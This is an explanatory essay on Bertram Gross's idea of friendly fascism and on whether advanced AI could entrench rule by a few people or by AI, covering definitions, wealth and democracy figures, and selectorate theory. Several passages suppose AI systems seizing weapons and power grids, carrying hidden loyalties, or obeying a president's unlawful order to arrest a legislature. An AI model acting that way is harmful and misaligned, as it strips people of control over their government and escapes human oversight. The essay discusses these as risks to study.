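# Friendly fascism and the risk that advanced technology entrenches rule by a few people or by AI

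## The question and the terms it needs

Friendly fascism is repressive rule by allied business and government elites who keep elections, parliaments and courts. The political scientist Bertram Gross used the term in 1980 to warn about the future of rich democracies. A related worry has since arisen about artificial intelligence (AI). Rulers have always needed other people to fight, administer and work for them, but machines that did those jobs could let a few people, or the machines themselves, rule without needing anyone's consent. People disagree about how likely such rule is, how long it would last and whether existing institutions would stop it.

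Two imagined countries show how differently advanced technology could entrench rule by a few people or by AI. In one, a president who is about to lose a vote in the legislature orders the army to close the building. An AI system plans the operation, picks the units least likely to refuse and sends each soldier directions through an earpiece. By morning the legislators are in custody, and armed drones guard the squares where a crowd might have gathered.

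In the other country, nobody arrests anyone. Elections happen on schedule, officials count the votes honestly, and the candidate who promises the largest payments wins. Incomes rise every year. But a handful of very rich people decide foreign policy, choose what the country invests in, and shape what voters read and believe. Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, described a future much like this for the United States in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice.

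The two places look very different. In both, most people have lost any means of stopping the decisions that govern their lives, and AI has made it easier for the rulers to do without these people.

### The older vocabulary

Authoritarian rule is government that people cannot remove through fair elections and that courts and law constrain only weakly. An authoritarian country can still hold elections. Russia votes regularly, yet Nord, Altman and colleagues (2026) count it as an electoral autocracy in *Democracy Report 2026*, the yearly survey of democracy around the world by the V-Dem Institute, a research centre at the University of Gothenburg. To count as an electoral democracy, a country needs free, fair and recurring elections, votes for all adults, parties that can form and compete freely, and reasonable freedom of speech and media. Its elected officials must also actually hold power.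 The rich country with honest vote counts would fail this last requirement, though an outside expert might have trouble noticing.

Totalitarian rule is authoritarian rule that also tries to control private life, information and belief. The Khmer Rouge, who ruled Cambodia from 1975 to 1979, emptied the cities, abolished money and broke up families. They murdered a quarter of all Cambodians, according to *Extreme power concentration*, Hadshar's 80,000 Hours article about AI.

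Oligarchy is rule by a small group, with or without elections. Venice is a textbook example. From 1297 it largely restricted membership of its Great Council to a set of noble families, and the nobility ran the republic until Napoleon ended it in 1797.

A coup is a sudden, illegal seizure of the government by a small group, usually soldiers or the people who command them. In 1967, just sixty troops deposed Christophe Soglo, the president of Dahomey, now Benin.

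Democratic backsliding is slower. People who already hold office weaken elections, courts and the free press step by step. Staffan Lindberg, the founding director of V-Dem, estimates that President Erdoğan took about ten years to suppress Turkey's democratic institutions (quoted in *Zaton demokracije na Zahodu*, on the Slovenian news site 24ur). Small dips in a country's record may mean nothing, so researchers need a threshold. *The world has recently become less democratic* (Our World in Data, 2022) explains a common one, based on V-Dem's electoral democracy score, which runs from 0 to 1. An episode of backsliding begins when the score drops by 0.01, and it counts only if the total fall reaches at least 0.10 before the score rises again or stands still for four years. The V-Dem Institute found nearly a quarter of the world's nations backsliding in 2025. Hadshar admits that the line between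 backsliding and a coup from above is blurry and that where to draw it is a political question.

### Extreme power concentration

All of these words are older than AI, and they mostly describe one country at a time. Extreme power concentration is a wider term, meaning that very few people hold unchecked power over everyone else. Hadshar says in *New 80k problem profile* that there is no consensus yet on how to think about it. Stead and Hobbs offer a definition careful enough to build on in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*. They follow the sociologist Max Weber in defining power as an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favours even when others resist. They then set three conditions, all of which must hold. AI must enable one actor or a small group to acquire power. The actor or group must use that power to severely disempower a majority of people. And the disempowerment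 must become entrenched, so that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it.

Acquisition can happen in several ways. One company or country may have better AI software than everyone else because its lead grew year by year, because its lead grew quickly once its AI systems began to improve AI systems, or because someone hacked the systems or built a hidden loyalty into them. It may own most of the chips and data centres. Or it may have the same AI as others but more resources to combine it with, such as a government's large security service.

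Stead and Hobbs write that disempowerment can be political, economic, military or epistemic, where "epistemic" refers to control over what people know and believe. Power is entrenched when it becomes hard to dislodge. Heads of state have historically depended on generals, spies and senior officials who could turn on them, and ordinary people have had some leverage because rulers needed them to work and fight. If AI systems did the work and the fighting, these checks would weaken. Rivals might also fall too far behind to mount a challenge, values built into the systems might outlive the leader who chose them, and society might come to depend on the systems too heavily to switch them off.

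The conditions are most useful for ruling things out. Stead and Hobbs report that Nvidia's chips made up 83 per cent of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026, that the Taiwanese firm TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced semiconductors, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. These shares bear only on acquisition. A chip maker with 83 per cent of a market can charge high prices, but it cannot jail its critics or cancel an election. Its customers can look for other suppliers, and governments can regulate it or break it up. A fortune that the stock market can shrink quickly is hardly entrenched either, whatever influence it buys in the meantime. Larry Ellison, the co-founder of Oracle, lost about $115 billion, or roughly 40 per cent of his fortune, in a single year, according to International Business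 Times' *10 Richest Men In The World* (2026).

The definition gives no measure of "severely" and leaves unclear whose majority counts. Stead and Hobbs have global disempowerment in mind, as does Hadshar, who reserves the term for a world where a few people make all of the important decisions about the future. Not even the most powerful government does that today, so on her usage a coup in one country would be a step towards extreme concentration. This seems too strict for most purposes, since nearly all the evidence about unchecked power comes from single countries, and it makes sense to speak of extreme concentration within one. Entrenchment is also better treated separately. A ruler who held a nation helpless for fifteen years and then fell would have done enormous harm without meeting the third condition. It would take further argument to show that such rule could become lock-in, a state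 in which a regime or a set of values is very hard to change for a very long time.

### How power is spread today

Any claim that AI would concentrate power needs a baseline, and Hadshar supplies one. When she wrote, over 800 million people lived on less than $3 a day, the three richest men in the world were together worth around $1 trillion, and almost six billion people lived in countries without free and fair elections. At the same time, global income inequality was falling, more than two billion people lived in electoral democracies, no country earned more than about a quarter of world output, and no company earned as much as 1 per cent. She gives the example of Walmart, the largest company by revenue, which took in $680 billion when the world produced $110 trillion, or about 0.6 per cent. That figure overstates Walmart's share of world output, because revenue includes what a shop pays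 its suppliers.

In newer figures, the sharpest change is at the top. On the Bloomberg index of 12 November 2026, reprinted by International Business Times, Elon Musk had $891 billion, Jeff Bezos $376 billion and Larry Page $259 billion, about $1.5 trillion in total. Musk had briefly passed $1 trillion in June, after shares in his company SpaceX began trading, according to TASS's *Musk’s wealth is $43 bln above combined fortune of world's next three* (2026). The ten richest people together had $2.8 trillion at the start of December, according to Forbes figures in Nairametrics' *Top 10 richest people in the world as of December 2026* (2026). The number of billionaires passed 3,000 for the first time, and together they owned nearly $20 trillion, according to a Swiss bank's count reported in Associated Press' *The number of billionaires surges past 3,000* (2026). These are all estimates and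 move with share prices.

The World Bank's *Poverty* page puts the number of people living on less than $3 a day at 811 million in 2026, down from 2.3 billion in 1990. But the World Bank's *Poverty, Prosperity, and Planet Report* (2026) describes progress as at a standstill.

Political power has also become more concentrated. Nord and colleagues count 6 billion people, 74 per cent of the world, in autocracies at the end of 2025, up from half in 2005. Some 2.2 billion live in democracies, but only 0.6 billion of those live in liberal democracies, which add working checks on the executive and a strong rule of law to fair elections. These totals depend heavily on how India is classed. V-Dem classes it as an autocracy, while another dataset, the Lexical Index, still classes it as a democracy, as Our World in Data points out. Counting India's 1.4 billion people as living in a democracy would leave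 about 4.6 billion people in autocracies and 3.6 billion in democracies.

The world is very unequal and, on most measures, less democratic than it was, but wealth and power are far from extremely concentrated. The combined fortunes of the three richest men equal about five days of world output. Most people cannot vote their government out, but there are 92 autocracies, and no single ruler controls them all.

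### Three questions that sort the outcomes

Three questions help distinguish these imagined futures: who decides, how they gained that power, and how their rule feels to the people under it. The possible answers combine in twelve ways.

| Who decides, and how they came to | Harsh for the ruled | Comfortable for the ruled |
|---|---|---|
| One ruler, suddenly | The country with the coup: AI-guided soldiers arrest the legislature for a president | A general seizes power with automated forces, then pays everyone generously |
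| One ruler, by degrees | An elected leader wears down courts and press for a decade, then jails critics | An elected leader does the same while living standards climb, and few object |
| An elite, suddenly | Officers and company heads take over together and rule by fear | The same people take over in a crisis and share out the wealth |
| An elite, by degrees | Business and government leaders join forces and crush unions and protest | The rich country: elections go on, and a handful of people settle what matters |
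| AI systems, suddenly | Systems that no longer obey anyone seize weapons and power grids | Such systems take control, keep people well fed and disregard their wishes |
| AI systems, by degrees | Institutions hand decisions to AI until people have neither income nor influence | People hand over the same decisions, live well and cannot take them back |

The two opening countries differ on all three questions. Gross's friendly fascism is a form of elite rule that arrives gradually and falls somewhere between harsh and comfortable.

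Hadshar sees no clean distinction between power concentrated in human hands and in AI systems, and expects many cases to involve some of both. For example, a ruling group that always followed an AI system's advice might keep its titles long after it had stopped deciding anything. The useful test is whether any group of people could still overrule the AI systems. Control is human-run when a small group decides and AI systems carry out its wishes, and AI-run when AI systems decide and no human group can overrule them. AI-run control could also arise slowly through gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence because AI replaces them step by step, without any seizure of power.

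Zershaaneh Qureshi, who interviewed Hadshar for 80,000 Hours, writes in summary that Hadshar warns slow economic and informational change could be just as dangerous as a deliberate grab for power.

The rich country is a harder case because its people are comfortable, and someone might fairly ask what is wrong with it. Hadshar grants that people without political power could still be materially well-off if the powerful allowed it, and that rulers who felt perfectly secure would have less reason to censor or torture. But that comfort would last only as long as the rulers' goodwill, and the population would have no way to make them maintain it. Even if the goodwill were somehow guaranteed, philosophers would disagree about whether anything was still wrong. Some think a say in one's own government is worth having for its own sake, so the rich country has lost something however well its people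 live. Others value it only as a protection against tyranny and would think nothing had been lost.

### AI agents and alignment

An AI agent is an AI system that takes a goal from someone and works towards it through many steps with little supervision. It can write and run programs, send messages and operate other software, and in an army it could direct drones or plan a raid. An AI system is aligned if it reliably does what the people directing it intend. Much of the fear about AI concerns unaligned systems that pursue some other end, but alignment gives no protection against the people who give the orders. A post on the forum LessWrong, also titled *Extreme power concentration*, assumes that researchers have solved alignment and argues that AI would then give immense power to whoever controls it, because it would replace the people whose help they used to need. A human colonel whom the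 president tells to arrest the legislature may refuse, stall or warn someone, but a perfectly obedient AI system would not. Its makers could train it to reject unlawful orders, but that is a different property from obedience, and they would have to choose to add it. Better alignment would also remove a possible deterrent to a coup, since, as Hadshar notes, people who want power may hesitate to rely on AI that could turn on them.

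## What Bertram Gross meant by friendly fascism, and how it differs from related ideas

Bertram Gross (1912–1997) drafted the bills that became the Employment Act of 1946 and the Humphrey-Hawkins Full Employment Act of 1978, and he served President Truman as executive secretary of the Council of Economic Advisers. From 1970 he was a professor at Hunter College in New York. On the jacket of his best-known book, the publisher credited him with both laws "in their original forms", according to the blogger Manifesto Joe (2007), in *Bertram Gross*. The qualification is there because Congress stripped both bills of their main provisions. The first began as a promise that the government would employ anyone who could not find private work. Its opponents did not want workers and unions to gain that much bargaining power, and the act that passed set only symbolic goals. Congress weakened the later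 bill in the same way, as Brian Martin of the University of Wollongong recounts in *US fascism?*, an essay on rereading Gross.

In 1970 Gross published "Friendly Fascism: A Model for America" in the magazine *Social Policy*. John D. Rockefeller III, an heir to the oil fortune, borrowed the phrase "friendly fascism" in a 1973 book, crediting Gross, and warned that something like it might follow if American leaders repressed the protest movements of the time. Gross's book, *Friendly Fascism: The New Face of Power in America*, came out in June 1980, five months before Ronald Reagan won the presidency.

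### The argument of the book

In excerpts that Premise Checker (2005) reproduced for a mailing list in *Bertram Gross*, Gross describes two opposing trends. One is a slow, powerful drift towards a repressive partnership of big business and big government. The other is a weaker tendency for ordinary people to seek a say in the decisions that affect them, at work and at home as well as in politics. He thought the first was more likely to prevail, because a series of crises would push leaders towards it.

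Gross had in mind the crises of the 1970s, when prices and unemployment were rising together, communist governments seemed to be gaining ground abroad, and too many people at home were taking the promises of democracy literally. He believed that a government could reduce inflation and unemployment together only by seriously limiting big business, and that business leaders would rather live with both because unemployment weakened the unions. He added the two rates together to make a "limited misery index", which stood near 20 at the start of 1980, and expected it to rise towards 30 under friendly fascism. Instead it had fallen to about 6 by 1998, when American unemployment averaged 4.5 per cent and inflation 1.6 per cent. Martin lists other failed forecasts, including that Central America might turn socialist and that communism might expand at capitalism's expense.

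These failed predictions seriously weaken Gross's argument, because he expected the crises to drive the whole process. But the mechanism he described does not depend on these particular crises. Martin points out that two decades before the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the War on Terror, Gross also warned that emergencies would let leaders speed up repression, often without meaning to.

Gross called the alliance of business and government "the Establishment" and tried to estimate its size. Robert Townsend, a former head of the car-rental firm Avis, had guessed that about 5,000 people ran America, with another 50,000 eager to replace them. Gross thought this far too low. He started with 4,000 to 6,000 people at the top, then added five times as many executive managers and ten junior members for each manager. His total was between a quarter and a third of a million people, less than 0.2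 per cent of the population but too many to fit in any convention hall. They quarrelled all the time. Some business leaders wanted quick profits, while others thought it wiser to pay for some welfare and keep the poor from rebelling. Gross compared business and government to a couple who argue but enjoy sharing a bed, and he thought it mattered little which of them was dominant.

Gross thought that many quarrelling people could move a country in one direction without a plan, and he compared this to a fire in a crowded nightclub. Without coordinating, everyone runs to where they think the exits are, and the people who know the building, or who are strongest, save themselves and may trample others. He thought leaders in a crisis behave in much the same way, and that their separate actions add up to a pattern. Few of them would see themselves as subversive. Some would only be trying to make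 money in a bad economy, and many would talk about freedom and human rights while they did it.

Gross's comparison to a crowd leaving a building explains less than he wanted it to. The crowd runs one way because the building has few doors, so he needed to show that the easiest response to each crisis leads towards repression. By his own account, it sometimes didn't. Most capitalist elites fought the welfare state and lost, then found that it supported demand for their products and calmed their opponents.

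Gross's friendly fascism needs no dictator. The president would matter more than before, but as the symbol of lawful government and a member of the alliance, "part of the tiger from the outset". Occasionally the White House would make a show of cracking down on business, mainly hurting small and medium-sized firms.

Friendly fascism would control people largely through information. Dale Wharton, who reviewed the book for the online magazine *Eclectica*, explains that the older fascists used ceaseless propaganda to stir people up, whereas the friendly kind would use opinion polls to monitor them and messages to keep them quiet. It would manage the elites through learned journals and the business press, and everyone else through television. Gross also described a three-level language that he called "triplespeak". Myths reassure the public. Jargon lets professionals discuss terrible things calmly,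 so that a nuclear war becomes a "nuclear exchange", and it keeps specialists in different fields from understanding one another. The people at the top speak plainly, but only in private. Triplespeak develops because it is useful, unlike the Newspeak of George Orwell's *1984*, which a ministry of truth invents. Scholars now use the term "spin dictators" for rulers who control people mainly through information and use little open terror, though a spin dictator is one identifiable person.

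The system would reward people who accepted it. The blog post *Friendly Fascism* (2023) reproduces Gross's outline, in which elites receive rationed shares of power and money, some people consume more, and social services depend on recipients' good behaviour. The system would also offer careers to its critics. Gross expected women to rise to high positions and predicted that one would soon sit on the Supreme Court, as Sandra Day O'Connor did in 1981. He thought such promotions could strengthen an oligarchy by drawing feminists into the existing hierarchy.

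A friendly fascist regime would use measured repression against people it could not influence with messages or rewards. In Gross's outline, low-level violence comes first, followed by inexpensive escalation by professionals, while ethnic conflict and scapegoats frighten people indirectly. The police might infiltrate hostile groups, and prisons might use drugs to subdue inmates. The repression would be inexpensive partly because most people would never experience it.

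Gross expected the change to come slowly. An advance in one area might coincide with a pause in another, and a repressive step might come with a superficial reform, so most people would notice nothing until late. This makes the theory hard to test. If a harsh law confirms it, and a generous law also confirms it because generosity wins consent, hardly anything can count against it. To make the theory testable, Gross would have had to say in advance which reforms the Establishment could not tolerate. The best candidate is probably a reform he had drafted himself, a guaranteed job for everyone, which Congress had twice refused to enact.

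Gross did not think friendly fascism was inevitable or had already arrived. As Martin notes, he pointed out that American workers still went on strike, people still exposed government misdeeds, and campaigners were fighting nuclear power and conscription. He even thought that friendly fascism might create the opposition that stopped it. He counted on help from insiders, since many of the people the system had bought off might change sides again. He advised activists to aim high and not to expect quick results.

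### How it differs from the fascism of Italy, Germany and Japan

Gross justified the word "fascism" with a history of the original regimes. Business groups gave Mussolini money while his squads burned down union offices, and in October 1922 he persuaded the leaders of the Italian manufacturers' association to help get him appointed premier. Hitler privately told Germany's largest industrialists that free enterprise could not survive in a democracy. Both men rewarded their backers by destroying the unions. Gross thought the conquest, militarism, racism and brutality of these regimes had plenty of precedents in older empires. In his view, the regimes were fascist because an alliance of big business and the state subverted constitutional government, and the uniforms and the leader were specific to their time and place.

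| | Italy, Germany and Japan | Friendly fascism |
|---|---|---|
| At the top | Dictators in Italy and Germany, a revered emperor in Japan | A president who keeps up the appearance of legality |
| Elections and parliaments | Stripped of power or abolished | Kept, and manipulated |
| Business and the state | Uneasy partners; the state also plunders business | Closer partners; the state plunders for business |
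| The public | Roused by marches, radio and film | Kept passive |
| Violence | Glorified | Hidden by distance and technical language |
| Race | A master race | A multi-ethnic elite and public |

Technology also separates the two. Gross quotes Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, who called Hitler's dictatorship the first in an industrial state in the age of technology. The new rulers would have far better equipment, including television, electronic monitoring and an "automated battlefield" on which the people who fire the missiles never see whom they kill. But in his account these are tools, and large companies' need to accumulate capital drives events. The tools also need people to operate them, and much of the ideology he describes exists to keep scientists, technicians and intellectuals in the middle and lower ranks loyal, so that the leaders do not have to purge them. Having to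 keep a third of a million people paid and persuaded is a weakness that rulers might not have if obedient machines did the work instead.

### What reviewers made of it, and a line he did not write

Jason Epstein reviewed Gross's book for The New York Review of Books in October 1980 and disliked nearly all of it, finding the prose close to impenetrable. He granted that the abuses Gross listed were abuses, but could not see how they added up to anything that could plausibly be called fascism, or how the supposed hierarchy of companies, universities, courts and media actually worked. He also thought the centres of American power were falling apart, noting that no recent president had served two full terms and that the big corporations were deep in debt. He denied that any "logic of events" had brought Hitler to power, and argued that the Nazi party might have died in Munich if the art school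 in Vienna had admitted him or if a policeman's bullet in 1923 had gone a few inches to the left.

Epstein was not always fair. He began by conceding that Gross saw no conspiracy, but later asked what "the plotters" decide at their secret meetings. His picture of a feeble presidency dated quickly, since Reagan won 49 states in 1984 and served two full terms. His point about Hitler is stronger than it first seems. A defender of Gross could reply that chance decides which demagogue turns up, and that frightened German elites would have found another. But Gross himself notes in his first chapter that fascist movements failed to overthrow the constitutional governments of the United States, Britain, France, Holland and Belgium. Those countries also had big businesses and went through the Depression. Since the same logic led to such different results in similar crises, it cannot predict much.

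The libertarian Karl Hess was kinder in Reason's *Fascism by Any Other Name*. He thought the evidence credible and the danger real, and objected mainly to Gross's remedy. Gross wanted guaranteed jobs, limits on profits and planning with the participation of citizens' movements. Hess replied that this would require another organisation with power over everyone, and that nobody had explained how to stop it from becoming oppressive. He believed that the giant corporations owed their size to the state, through licences, taxes and protection from competitors, and would not survive in a free market. Gross partly shared Hess's worry about oppression, and admitted that his own employment laws could become instruments of harsh control.

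The political scientist Alan Wolfe attacked Gross's title in *Contemporary Sociology* in September 1981. He wrote that fascism is terror and barbarity, and that it happens only when someone wills it and seizes the state. Benjamin Ivry, who quotes the review in *The New European*, thinks that Gross foresaw some current events, such as a corporate-funded radical right that manipulates democratic procedures, but that his view of television as a sedative was not new.

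The book also had admirers. Gaddis Smith, a Yale historian, called it an "insightful lament" in *Foreign Affairs*. William Shirer, who wrote *The Rise and Fall of the Third Reich*, said that he had seen nothing better on how America might "go fascist democratically", and Open Road Media still uses the line to promote the book on its *Friendly Fascism* page. Martin, looking back after some forty years, credits Gross with foreseeing more inequality, insecure work and a stronger radical right. But Martin chose which successes to list, and several of these trends were already under way in 1980.

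Many people know Gross only through words that he probably never wrote. On 9 November 2016, the day after Donald Trump won the presidency, the film-maker Michael Moore told his six million Twitter followers that, according to Gross, the next wave of fascism would come with a friendly face instead of cattle cars and camps. Ivry rightly calls this a misquotation, but then gives a longer version as Gross's "exact words", in which the fascists arrive with "a smiley face and maybe a TV show". That version appears to be Moore's own remark from the days after the election, and its mention of "21st-century fascists" would be odd in a book from 1980. Gross did write "It would be fascism with a smile", in a passage about an America of credit cards and executive lunches.

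The misquotation encouraged a wider habit of treating the book as a prediction of Trump. The publisher Black Rose Books, on its page for *Friendly Fascism*, describes Trump's 2016 victory as part of a descent into fascism that Gross had largely predicted. Trump rejects the comparison, and told a rally in October 2024 that he was "the opposite of a Nazi". Ivry objects that Trump does not fit the book. Gross imagined a smooth figurehead for a united establishment, whereas Trump spent his first term in public fights with the press, the intelligence agencies and much of the government.

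Reagan seemed a closer match, but he left office on schedule in January 1989, and his opponents controlled the House of Representatives throughout his presidency. The economist Robert Lekachman had written that if America ever had an authoritarian regime, Reagan was "tailored to the image of a friendly fascist", and Gross quoted him with approval in an introduction written after Reagan took office. Hess had meanwhile called Senator Edward Kennedy, a liberal Democrat, the "white knight of friendly fascism", so voters could learn little from a label that critics applied to both men.

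### Does the word fit?

Historians of fascism agree on much of what is central to it, though they disagree about where its boundaries lie. Roger Griffin, in *The Nature of Fascism* (1991), identifies its core as a populist ultranationalism that promises the rebirth of a decaying nation. Stanley Payne, in *A History of Fascism* (1995), adds mass mobilisation, a party militia and a charismatic style of leadership. Robert Paxton, in *The Anatomy of Fascism* (2004), describes a mass party of nationalist militants who see their community as a victim, work uneasily with traditional elites, abandon democratic liberties and believe in redemption through violence.

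Gross's system has almost none of this. Its rulers want a public too passive to march. They have no adored leader and don't need ultranationalism or the idea of national rebirth. They hide their violence, whereas Paxton's fascists are proud of theirs. The one clear overlap is the bargain with traditional elites, but for Paxton there must also be a mass party to make that bargain.

Gross complained of friends who would recognise fascism only in the form it took in their youth. He could point to Japan, where senior officers crushed the radicals who attempted a coup in 1936 and then brought in what he called "fascism from above". If Japan counts, fascism does not need a dictator or a successful mass movement. But Paxton and Payne both doubt that imperial Japan was fascist, and Paxton sees it as closer to a military dictatorship that mobilised its people from above. Gross's case for using the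 word "fascism" therefore relies heavily on Japan, the most disputed of his three examples.

A second difficulty comes from his own evidence. He traces the alliance of business and government in Italy to the First World War, when industrialists and officials sat on planning boards, and he says the same description would fit many other countries. Britain and the United States had such boards too, and both remained democracies, so partnership between business and the state cannot be what makes a regime fascist. That leaves repression as the distinguishing feature, but many repressive governments have not been fascist.

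Gross's argument doesn't need the word "fascism", and I think it is stronger without it. The word leads readers to look for black shirts, which Gross himself thought would make them miss the danger. He claims that allied business and government leaders can keep elections and parliaments while preventing voters from changing the most important decisions and punishing those who try. We can test this in each country by checking whether the government ever adopts policies that the largest companies oppose, and what happens to people who organise against those companies.

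### Older and newer relatives

Alexis de Tocqueville, a French aristocrat who toured the United States in 1831, imagined a gentle tyranny in the second volume of *Democracy in America* (1840). In it, equal citizens are absorbed in family and small pleasures while a huge central government looks after them and regulates their lives with petty rules. They elect their guardians every so often, then go back to obeying. Later writers called this soft despotism. Tocqueville's citizens lose power because equality has left each of them to face the state alone, whereas Gross attributes the loss to unequal wealth.

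The docile citizens Tocqueville described still vote, so high election turnout would not refute him. Strong independent associations would, because he thought they were the best protection against this kind of rule. Sweden and Denmark have large governments and many rules, yet roughly two-thirds of employees there belong to trade unions, so a big state evidently does not have to leave its citizens isolated.

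In Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World* (1932), rulers keep control through pleasure rather than petty rules. Ten World Controllers run a society that grows children in bottles, sorts them into castes, and teaches them in their sleep to like their place. Adults get casual sex and a drug called soma. Almost nobody wants to rebel, and the few misfits go to live on islands. Huxley also predicted, in a letter to Orwell in October 1949, that within a generation the world's rulers would find infant conditioning and hypnosis with drugs more efficient than clubs and prisons. He was wrong, since rulers in the 1970s still relied on prisons.

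By "friendly", Gross meant the manner of the rulers. He expected daily life to go from bad to worse for most Americans, with fewer services, more pollution and less secure jobs, whereas the people in Huxley's *Brave New World* are content.

The idea closest to Gross's is "inverted totalitarianism", which Sheldon Wolin, a political theorist at Princeton, set out in *Democracy Incorporated* (2008). Wolin thought that the United States had reversed the Nazi system in three ways. Corporations dominate the American state, whereas the Nazi state dominated business. American politics leaves people bored, insecure and inclined to stay at home instead of keeping them in constant excitement, as the Nazis did. And an American president is a product of the system, whereas Hitler built his. In Wolin's account, corporate and government elites rule through lobbying, managed elections and economic anxiety.

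A surge of political participation ought to count against Wolin's theory, and about two-thirds of eligible Americans voted in 2020, the highest share in over a century. Wolin could answer that voting between two managed choices gives people no power, but then his theory becomes as hard to test as Gross's. His label, "inverted totalitarianism", also fits poorly, because a government that lets people read, worship and complain as they like is a poor example of totalitarian rule, even an inverted kind.

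"Technofascism" has at least two meanings. The historian Janis Mimura, in *Planning for Empire* (2011), applies it to the officials and army officers who ran Japan's wartime economy and believed that technical experts should plan a whole society for the purposes of the state. They used industrial planning, colonial rule and force. Mimura's claim would be wrong if these planners had little say over policy. In February 2025 the journalist Kyle Chayka revived the word in *The New Yorker* to describe the influence of Elon Musk and other technology executives on the second Trump administration. In this version, wealthy engineers rule through government data and software, and by removing officials who stand in their way. The administration replied that an elected president had asked Musk to cut waste. Musk left his government role at the end of that May and fell out publicly with the president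 within days. The president stayed in power after the quarrel, which suggests that Musk was not in charge.

Writers on "digital fascism" usually describe a movement that does not yet rule anyone. Maik Fielitz and Holger Marcks, two German researchers on the far right, argued in *Digital Fascism* (2019) that social media let fascist ideas spread without a party or a leader, as large numbers of users pass on stories of national decline and threat. The movement they describe has the mass following and the longing for rebirth that Gross's idea lacks, so the word "fascism" fits it better. Evidence that such politics grow just as fast where people spend little time online would count against their argument. Levi Boxell, Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro found in 2017 that polarisation in the United States had risen most among older people, who used the internet and social media least. Their finding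 concerns polarisation rather than fascism, but it is a reason to be careful about blaming the technology.

The historian Jill Lepore does not use the word "fascism". In "The Artificial State", a *New Yorker* essay of November 2024, she describes a system of digital communication that companies own and political strategists use to automate public debate. Citizens become targets for tested messages, and government comes to depend on the system. She insists that none of this is secret. Elected officials still hold office, but the system's owners decide how people hear from them and from one another. Her worry would be weaker if the messages had little effect, and there is some evidence for that. In 2018 Joshua Kalla and David Broockman pooled 49 field experiments and estimated that campaign contact and advertising in American general elections had, on average, no effect on which candidate people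 chose. But those experiments tested leaflets, phone calls and visits, and came before chatbots that could argue with each voter separately.

### Technologies that serve power and technologies that require it

Lepore and the writers on technofascism do not settle how much of the problem comes from the technology itself. The political theorist Langdon Winner addressed that question in "Do Artifacts Have Politics?", an essay published in 1980, the same year as Gross's book. He distinguished two ways a technology can be political.

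In the first, people arrange a technology so that it serves some of them at the expense of others, though they could have arranged it differently. In the 1880s Cyrus McCormick installed new moulding machines in his Chicago factory that made worse castings at a higher cost. But unskilled men could run the machines, which let him replace the skilled men who had organised the union. He stopped using the machines once the union was destroyed. Winner's more famous example is a set of low bridges on Long Island, which he says the planner Robert Moses designed to keep out buses, and with them poor and black passengers. Later scholars have disputed that story, partly because the law already barred buses from those roads.

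In the second, the technology requires a certain kind of authority. Winner's clearest case is the atomic bomb. Any country that has the bomb needs secrecy and a strict chain of command, because it can't let the people who guard the bomb vote on its use. He also allowed for a weaker version, in which a technology is only more compatible with one kind of politics. Advocates of solar power said this of solar panels, which a household or a village can run for itself.

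Nearly everything on Gross's list belongs to the first kind. An opposition party, for example, can also broadcast on television and commission polls. The remedy in such cases is to change who owns the technology or how it works. With the second kind, a society has to either go without the technology or accept the authority that comes with it.

Artificial intelligence has features of both kinds. A robot soldier belongs with the first, since its makers can choose whether it refuses unlawful orders. The data centres behind the most capable systems look more like the bomb, because only a few organisations can afford them. But Winner also distinguished the authority needed to operate a technology from the politics of the society around it. Democracies, for example, have kept nuclear weapons under military discipline for decades and still voted out the people in charge of them.

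## Why rulers have needed the ruled, and how automation could end that need

Voters can dismiss a president who commands nuclear weapons because soldiers, officials and almost everyone else accept the result. The Scottish philosopher David Hume thought that every government depends on such acceptance. In his 1741 essay *Of the First Principles of Government*, he asked why the many submit so easily to the few. He reasoned that the many are always stronger, so rulers have "nothing to support them but opinion". Even a Roman emperor who could force his unarmed subjects to obey needed the willing support of his guards.

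Dean Ball quoted the remark in September 2026, in a personal essay that launched the blog of OpenAI's Strategic Futures team. He wrote that a state has always relied on soldiers, police and a large bureaucracy to use force, and on taxes on people's wages and products to pay for them. Autonomous weapons may soon let a state use force without willing soldiers. Data centres could supply its revenue, and software could run most of its offices. The public might then have little or no bargaining power, even if elections continued.

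Ball inserts the word "popular" before "opinion" when quoting Hume, which makes Hume sound more democratic than he was. The Roman emperor in Hume's example could ignore popular opinion as long as his guards stayed loyal. Ordinary Romans had little leverage over him even though he had no machines to fight for him, so it matters how many people a ruler needs and which ones.

The argument that automation could free rulers from the ruled has three premises:

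1. Rulers need large numbers of people to fight for them, run the government and produce the wealth they tax.
2. Because these people can refuse, rulers have to offer them something in return, such as services, rights or a vote.
3. AI systems and robots could eventually do the fighting, the administration and the producing.

If all three are true, most people could lose their leverage, and rulers with such machines could stop offering them anything. Gradual disempowerment could also cause this loss, without any ruler intending it.

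Rose Hadshar, in her interview with 80,000 Hours, explains why labour is an unusual kind of leverage. A government can lock a worker up, but it can't confiscate her ability to work and hand it to somebody else. Labour is also hard to buy in bulk. A billionaire with a large project has to find people who have the right skills and don't object to the plan, and organisations become inefficient beyond a certain size. If AI could do any job, he could buy more computing power and run more copies of it. Hadshar would expect only a moderate concentration of power if AI never improved beyond what exists today.

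### How many supporters a ruler needs

Selectorate theory is a way to count the people a ruler depends on. *Political Competition and Economic Growth* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2001) gives a short account of it. The selectorate, S, is everyone with some chance of becoming one of the ruler's essential supporters. The winning coalition, W, is the part of the selectorate whose support the ruler must keep to stay in power.

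When Richard I of England died in 1199, the selectorate was 197 barons and the pope. In the United States it is every eligible voter. Bill Clinton's winning coalition in 1992 was at most the 43 per cent of voters who voted for him. All adults could vote in Saddam Hussein's Iraq too, but he stayed in power through the Republican Guard and his own clan.

A ruler can reward supporters with private goods that only they receive, such as cash, government contracts or permission to take bribes. He can also supply public goods that benefit everyone, such as clean water, honest courts and schools. Private goods become expensive as his coalition of supporters grows, because he has to pay each supporter separately, whereas a water system costs the same however many supporters drink from it. A ruler therefore does best by paying off his coalition when it is small and supplying public goods when it is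 large.

A larger selectorate can make a ruler's supporters more loyal. A supporter who deserts the ruler for a challenger can't be sure of a place in the new coalition. If places are handed out at random, her chance is W/S, the size of the winning coalition divided by the size of the selectorate. In the Soviet Union almost any citizen could in principle replace a disloyal official, so officials had good reason to stay loyal.

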